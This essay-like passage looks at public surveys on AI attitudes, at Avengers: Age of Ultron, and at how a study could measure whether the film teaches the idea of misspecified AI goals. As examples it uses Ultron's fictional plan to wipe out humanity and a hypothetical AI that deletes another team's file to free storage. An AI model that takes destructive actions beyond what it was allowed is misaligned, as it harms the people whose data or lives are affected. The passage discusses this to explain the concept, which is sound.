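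Many people say they learn about AI from films or television shows. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people online in eight countries in July 2019. Asked where they learned about AI, 40% said films or television shows, just behind social media at 45% and television reports at 42%. Only 13% mentioned their own experience of products that use AI. Kelley and colleagues also cite an American survey by the investment firm Blumberg in which 58% got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure combines three very different sources.

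When the researchers asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, some people named films. The team used one code for Skynet or Terminator and another for every other film, show, book or character, so any mention of Ultron would have been counted under the second code.

A survey in Britain had similar results. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) presented people with eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that people thought the benefits outweighed the concerns for only two of the eight. About half could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. That quarter would probably see a film about an army of robots as literally about AI, and might not consider the instructions behind the robots important.

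Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do in the next ten years, including perceiving humans as a threat. That item is closer to a question about motive than most survey questions are, but it describes a frightened or hostile machine, and the machine in the worked example about wars doesn't need to feel threatened.

The film earned $72.3 million in South Korea, where Marvel shot part of it. That is about $1.40 per person, compared with about $1.30 in the United States and Canada. Yet when Kelley and colleagues asked people how they felt about AI four years later, 14% of South Koreans gave a worried answer, against 30% of Americans. South Koreans were also the most likely to call AI useful. The countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove anything about one film, but it suggests that many people can enjoy Ultron without becoming afraid of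 AI.

### Do films change people's minds?

*Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) found some sign that fictional robots affect what people expect of real ones. In its online study of 433 people, those who knew more fictional robots that they saw as bad were also more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. The paper describes this as an increase in negative expectations, but the study measured everything at one time. People who already fear robots may find more of the fictional ones sinister, or remember them better.

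In other surveys, films play a modest part in people's views of AI. University of Delaware researchers found that science fiction was one of many factors in American views (*New survey finds science fiction one of many factors*, 2020). In *Conditional Values* (2026), the most consistent predictor of attitudes to AI across countries was a general belief that science and technology do good. Leaving that question out of a statistical model lowered the model's score by about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even this predictor added little to the model, so any effect of one superhero film is likely to be small.

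Only an experiment could separate the film's effect from the attitudes people brought to it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that 12.4%, about 31, used survey experiments. Almost none of that research covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) studied science fiction films directly, but through an exploratory survey of 151 students at one Indian university. No published experiment seems to have tested people before and after they watched *Age of Ultron*.

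### What would an experiment have to measure?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a model for studying this. The researchers surveyed people about AI before and after giving them a packet of material to read, to learn whether describing AI in human terms changed readers' opinions. Participants also wrote a short description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up the packet's language.

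Researchers could replace the packet with a film or episode and assign viewers to three groups at random. One group would watch *Age of Ultron*, another would watch "What If... Ultron Won?", an animated episode with less resentment, and the third would watch a Marvel film without an AI villain. If the episode's viewers understood the goal problem better than those who watched *Age of Ultron*, that would be some evidence that Ultron's anger makes the problem harder to understand, although the two also differ in length and style.

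Questions for viewers would have to test whether they can tell a machine that hates us from a machine with the wrong goal. Asking only whether they were more afraid would not be enough, since a viewer could leave terrified without understanding that difference.

| Question | Answer if Ultron seemed hateful | Answer if his goal seemed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Ultron try to kill everyone? | He was angry with Stark | Stark wanted peace, and people start wars |
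| Would he have been safe if he had liked Stark? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An AI told to free up storage deletes another team's file. Why? | It turned against its users | Its instructions didn't mention other people's files |

Viewers should answer the first question in their own words, because a list of options would reveal the idea. The last question matters most because viewers who don't understand the idea can still repeat a line about peace and extinction, but they are much less likely to apply the idea correctly to an everyday case without robots.

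Suppose 20% of people in the third group explained the deleted file correctly, and the researchers wanted to detect a rise to 30% among those who had seen *Age of Ultron*. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), they would need about 290 people in each group, or 870 altogether. To detect a rise to only 25%, they would need nearly 1,100 in each group. Showing a 141-minute film to that many people costs more than sending them something to read, which may be one reason nobody has done it.

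Another difficulty is that asking people about AI before the film tells them what to look for. Researchers could hide those questions among others about crime or the weather, or skip them for half of each group and see whether the answers after the film differ. They should also ask again some months later, because viewers may remember Ultron's temper longer than his reasons.

An experiment run now could not show what audiences thought in 2015. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll of Americans, 51% said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. Many people watching the film today have had a chatbot respond to something other than what they meant, so they can relate the story to their own experience in a way that few viewers could when it came out.

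### Ultron as shorthand

Later writers also use vocabulary that was rare in 2015. Confusing Middle's *Examining the AI Threat in Avengers* (2025), a post on a personal blog, explains alignment in a clause and says people working on it are "essentially trying to prevent an Ultron scenario". It calls Ultron perfectly aligned with his stated goal of peace and catastrophically misaligned with human values. Popular Science made nearly the same point in 2015 but first had to introduce Bostrom and the term "perverse instantiation", while the blogger could assume that readers had already heard arguments about alignment.

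The blogger uses Ultron's name as shorthand for a way AI can go wrong. In the week of the film's release, the makers of a web video used it for a level of ability when they asked how soon we would have "Ultron-level AI". The blogger's use is much closer to the problem of misspecified goals, but one blog post can't tell us what the public thinks, and two examples don't make a trend.

Older readings of the film persist alongside the new one, even within the post. The blogger also calls the film a digital *Frankenstein*, gives a section to fathers and sons, and compares Ultron to somebody radicalised by social media. He admires the moment when Ultron tells the Avengers they are "confusing peace with quiet". That line weakens the idea that Ultron is perfectly aligned with peace, because a planet without people would be quiet, and Ultron himself says that quiet is not the same as peace.

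Although the blogger explains the film in terms of alignment, he remembers its villain as the injured party. He describes Ultron as hurt when Wanda turns against him, and has him ask her, "How could you?" In the film, Wanda says this to Ultron after she has seen what he plans to do to everyone.
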